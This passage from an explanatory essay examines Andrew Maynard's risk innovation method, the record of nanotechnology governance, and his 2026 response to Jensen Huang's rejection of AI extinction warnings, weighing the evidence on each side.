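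The worksheet makes a company think about people like the cleaner but does not require it to consult them. In the 2024 trial, employees of partner organisations wrote down what they thought communities valued. Maynard and Scragg also relied on their own judgment when they applied the method to brain implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, suggesting that communities would value social equity, fair work practices, and stability and security. A company could therefore complete every step and still miss the harm if it guesses wrong about what people value.

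Maynard and Scragg themselves acknowledge that their method can seem to favour the company, and that its success depends on innovators' willingness to take ethics seriously. In Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation*, Maynard says some people still hold the outdated attitude that they should innovate as fast as possible and trust somebody to solve any problems. A founder who thinks this way has little reason to use the worksheet. Fear of a backlash might change the founder's mind, but only if customers can find out what the company is doing and take their money elsewhere. The kitchen assistant's manufacturer, for example, could share recordings for years without anyone in the house knowing.

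Risk innovation can help a willing company find harms that the law has missed, but it cannot force a company to stop, so these cases require law. Maynard and Garbee accept that government can set "crude boundaries" for innovators, and in ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024) Maynard calls for "agile regulation" that keeps pace with the industry.

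## How the essay has been cited and how Maynard now applies its argument to AI

When Maynard explains risk innovation today, he refers readers to "Why we need risk innovation", his other 2015 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*. He did so in the slides for a talk at CSPO (*Responsible Artificial Intelligence*; Maynard, 2023) and again in a November 2026 newsletter. Neither mentions "Navigating the fourth industrial revolution" or uses the Forum's phrase.

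The only confirmed citation of the essay is Maynard's own, in his January 2016 reading list. He presented the list's ten texts as an introduction to the social side of the fourth industrial revolution, and put the essay directly after a 2007 article by Mihail Roco on governing converging technologies. The passage he chose is about sharing responsibility for convergence, so he was citing the essay for its argument rather than for the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" in its title.

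In November 2015, Nicholas Davis of the Forum credited Maynard with the phrase "fusing technologies" in *5 ways of understanding the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Davis, 2015). He did not name a title, so he may have been thinking of the essay or of something Maynard said elsewhere. Davis applied the phrase to gene editing, which was spreading partly because people could share information on global platforms and buy RNA and gene sequencing online.

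Writers who needed a source for the term "fourth industrial revolution" had a better-known one in Schwab. Christie (2017), for example, cited Schwab in *Progressing the health agenda*, which discusses responsible innovation in health technology, a subject close to Maynard's. Other scholars may well have cited Maynard's essay, but its influence on them is uncertain. Its argument is easier to trace in his later work on AI.

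### The case from nanotechnology

In 2023 Maynard and Sean Dudley, a fellow scholar of innovation, published a commentary called "Navigating advanced technology transitions using lessons from nanotechnology", which they explained for general readers in The Conversation. They write that twenty years earlier nanotechnology, which works at the scale of atoms and molecules, was in much the same position as AI. Its supporters called it "the next industrial revolution", and people worried about their jobs. Some feared extinction by self-replicating "nanobots" that would turn everything on Earth into copies of themselves, the "gray goo" scenario that Bill Joy's article in *Wired* had made prominent. Campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth disputed assurances that the technology was safe, and environmental extremists targeted nanotechnology researchers with bombs.

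People in nanotechnology had watched the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared it would turn against their field too. The United States responded with a large programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in January 2000 and Congress made long-term in December 2003. According to *NNI at 20 years*, an official retrospective, more than thirty agencies take part, and public spending on research had reached about $40 billion by 2023.

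Maynard and Dudley focus mainly on whom the initiative consulted. It brought researchers and companies together with teachers, activists and policymakers to plan how the technology should develop, and the 2003 law committed the government to this kind of broad participation. The federal government then funded further work, including a centre on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State. Internationally, the field produced consensus standards, and the OECD ran its own initiatives.

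The work felt much less orderly at the time. Maynard compares it to whack-a-mole, because every solution seemed to bring up a new problem. He co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications, so he is partly judging his own work when he and Dudley call such efforts "pivotal" to the technology's responsible development. As evidence of success, they cite the many technologies that now rely on nanoscale engineering, including some of the hardware that runs AI.

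Maynard and Dudley found AI development in 2023 far more closed. The White House was consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They want developers and governments to involve people from outside the field early and often, because these people can often understand what a model would mean for them even if they don't know how it works. The 2015 essay also called for a collaborative effort, and Maynard and Dudley now support that call with a historical example.

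### Did consultation make the difference?

Maynard and Dudley show that a successful industry followed wide consultation, but not that the consultation caused the success. *NNI at 20 years* estimates that revenue from products that need nanotechnology to compete grew by about 25% a year between 2000 and 2020, to about $3 trillion. Public research funding is an obvious alternative explanation for that growth, and the industry might have grown just as fast with far less consultation.

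The absence of a disaster is hard to interpret too. The gray goo scenario didn't need preventing, because the nanobots were never built. Work on more ordinary hazards probably did some good. In *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (World Economic Forum, 2017), Hilary Sutcliffe writes that people took nearly a century to respond to clear signs that asbestos was dangerous, and that this made them more concerned about the toxicity of nanoparticles. But toxicologists could have learned that lesson without consulting the public.

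Sutcliffe wrote this less flattering history in consultation with some members of the Forum's nanotechnology council. Maynard had worked with them as the council's co-chair until 2016. Sutcliffe quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished everyone had spent less time on the "ology" and more on working out what they really had to worry about, and who said, "We probably lost ten years because of this."

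Sutcliffe's explanation is that nanotechnology was a brand, designed to attract funding, for what people used to call chemistry or materials science. The usual definition covers materials with features smaller than 100 nanometres, a cut-off she calls a "remarkably poor predictor" of whether something is dangerous. Regulators had to start from what scientists and companies promised, which distracted them from the hazards.

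The ten-year figure is one campaigner's guess, and he does not blame consultation for the delay. Sutcliffe herself criticises companies for becoming defensive rather than engaging early. She also complains that people spent years discussing a category when they should have discussed particular materials.

The public may also have been calmer than Maynard and Dudley suggest. Sutcliffe reports that people in public consultations mostly supported new technology if it served a good purpose. A consultation for the German government found most of the aversion to nanotechnology among experts and academics. Labels on cosmetics in the European Union in 2013 apparently did not affect sales, yet companies were removing the word "nano" from packaging because they feared a backlash.

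Consultation cannot be given much credit for preventing a rebellion if the public was never close to one, though it may be part of the reason people stayed calm. Christie faces the same difficulty in judging the Human Genome Project, whose leaders examined ethical, legal and social questions from the start. She asks whether that made the public more comfortable with genetic testing and answers "Probably". No one can say much more than that about the effect of consultation on nanotechnology.

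Sutcliffe's advice to discuss particular hazards is better supported, and it applies to AI because the term covers both chatbots and programs that design proteins. The 100-nanometre rule has a counterpart in the California and New York laws, which select AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. Consultation may also be harder to arrange for AI. The US government paid for much of the early nanotechnology research and could attach conditions to its money, but private companies pay for most of the work on the largest AI models.

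### Jensen Huang and the early warnings

In September 2026 a public quarrel broke out over who could be trusted to judge AI's dangers. Huxiu's Chinese article *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026) traces the quarrel to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post that eventually drew 170 million views, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of risking everyone's lives by rushing towards superintelligence. Several AI safety researchers then publicly voiced their own concerns.

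Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed a week later at the All-In Summit in California. He said that estimates such as a 10% chance of extinction were made up, because nobody had solid grounds for putting a number on a catastrophe ten years away. He cited earlier predictions that had failed. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but a decade later there were more jobs for radiologists than ever. Huang argued that this prediction had distorted the supply of radiologists and worsened a shortage. He also cited the prediction that AI would write 90% of code, which is a poor example of a failure because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

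Huang does not deny that AI carries risks. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that safety is an engineering problem that the companies building AI are well placed to solve. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he also said labs unable to control their models should not release them, and that he supported auditors. At the summit he had compared these auditors to financial ones, with several independent organisations checking the labs' procedures. They would concentrate on labs with enormous computing power and leave ordinary developers alone.

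Huang was harsher about people who warn of extinction. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called their predictions "hurtful", and *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he suspects AI leaders have their own motives for wanting a slowdown. Huang also has a motive to oppose one, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips.

Jensen Huang's doubts about precise forecasts are reasonable, but he does not apply them to his own. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026) reports his view that predictions of humanity's destruction within a few years are not based on science. In the same interview he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, which is also a probability and a far more confident one than 10%. Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) contrasts this with his advice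 weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, because a company can lose control of a product without ending the world.

Maynard responded with *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026), a collection of analyses on his website that covers events up to 27 September. It compares Huang's position with *Late lessons from early warnings*, two reports that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. The reports contain more than thirty case histories of technologies and the early warnings about them that people missed, heeded or exaggerated.

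The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 helped extensively to prepare the collection at Maynard's request, and he reviewed the result, so much of it is not in his own words. The first three analyses leave out his views to keep them independent. The fourth is an essay by Claude, which Maynard also published as the second of three newsletter articles on Huang. Later analyses interpret his published work and label each claim about his position as stated, implied or inferred, so even these can't simply be quoted as his opinion. Claude may not be a neutral judge, because its maker, Anthropic, employs some of the people whose warnings Huang rejected.

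The third analysis identifies points on which the case histories support Huang, others on which they challenge him, and some lessons that do not carry over to AI. The sixth finds both agreement and disagreement between Huang and Maynard's work. This is a sensible way to use the reports, since a selection of cases cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right. Ignoring a good warning can do harm, as with asbestos, an example Sutcliffe also takes from the reports, but so can believing a bad one, as in Huang's example of radiologists. Asbestos does count against treating safety purely as engineering, because the signs of danger were clear for decades before people acted on them, and better technical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem.

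Maynard gave his own answer on 29 September in the third newsletter article, "Is AI safety just engineering, or is there more to it?" As he summarised it in *Jensen Huang’s resignation as NVIDIA’s CEO reveals a very human vulnerability* (Maynard, 2026), an engineering mindset alone cannot easily resolve some risks, including those that come from how people behave. He wrote this summary on 12 November, when Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, and called the resignation a "textbook case" of an overlooked weakness with an outsized effect.

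The chief executive's resignation is not a very good example. Investors have long known that a company can depend too heavily on one person, and a resignation is little evidence of whether engineers can make AI safe. Maynard expected less disruption than some people were predicting.

Huang's own proposal gives Maynard a better argument. Financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules written by others, and AI auditors would need rules too. Maynard's "orphan risks" have no agreed standards or tools. An auditor could check whether a lab had tested its model for help with weapons, if a standard required the test, but could not check for people's loss of control over their own decisions until somebody had decided that this loss mattered and how to measure it. Engineers can help measure it, but deciding what matters involves everyone affected, which is close to what Maynard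 has argued since 2015.

### What has changed since 2015

Maynard's December 2023 slides contain his clearest later version of the claim that governance cannot keep up. He compares how long a technology's consequences take to appear with how long people need to find a response. If a harm takes twenty years to spread and a law takes five, legislators can make a mistake and still correct it. If the harm spreads in one year, trial and error no longer works. Maynard asks whether AI could push society past the point where trial and error works.

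This version does not depend on a fourth industrial revolution, or even on convergence. Researchers could in principle test it by measuring both times for a particular harm, though Maynard does not. His comparison also raises a problem for the remedy he draws from nanotechnology, because consultation takes time. Nearly four years passed between Clinton's announcement and the 2003 law. If AI's consequences arrive as fast as Maynard fears, a consultation that slow would help only if it started well before the harm.

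Governments have become much more active on AI since the essay appeared. In 2015 no single American agency was responsible for AI. Maynard's 2023 slides list a US executive order, a European deal on the AI Act, a new British AI Safety Institute and initiatives from the United Nations and China, all from the previous two months or so. He still concluded that powerful new technologies would need "equally novel approaches to governance and oversight".

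Maynard has replaced the Forum's phrase "fourth industrial revolution" with "advanced technology transitions", which is now also part of his job title. AI, once one item on a list of technologies, is now at the centre of his work. In July 2026 he released a paper on orphan risks at the companies building the most advanced models, one of a series of experiments in using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for academic research. It applies risk innovation, a method he developed for start-ups, to some of the most powerful companies in the world, which have far less reason than start-ups to fear losing an investor or a customer.
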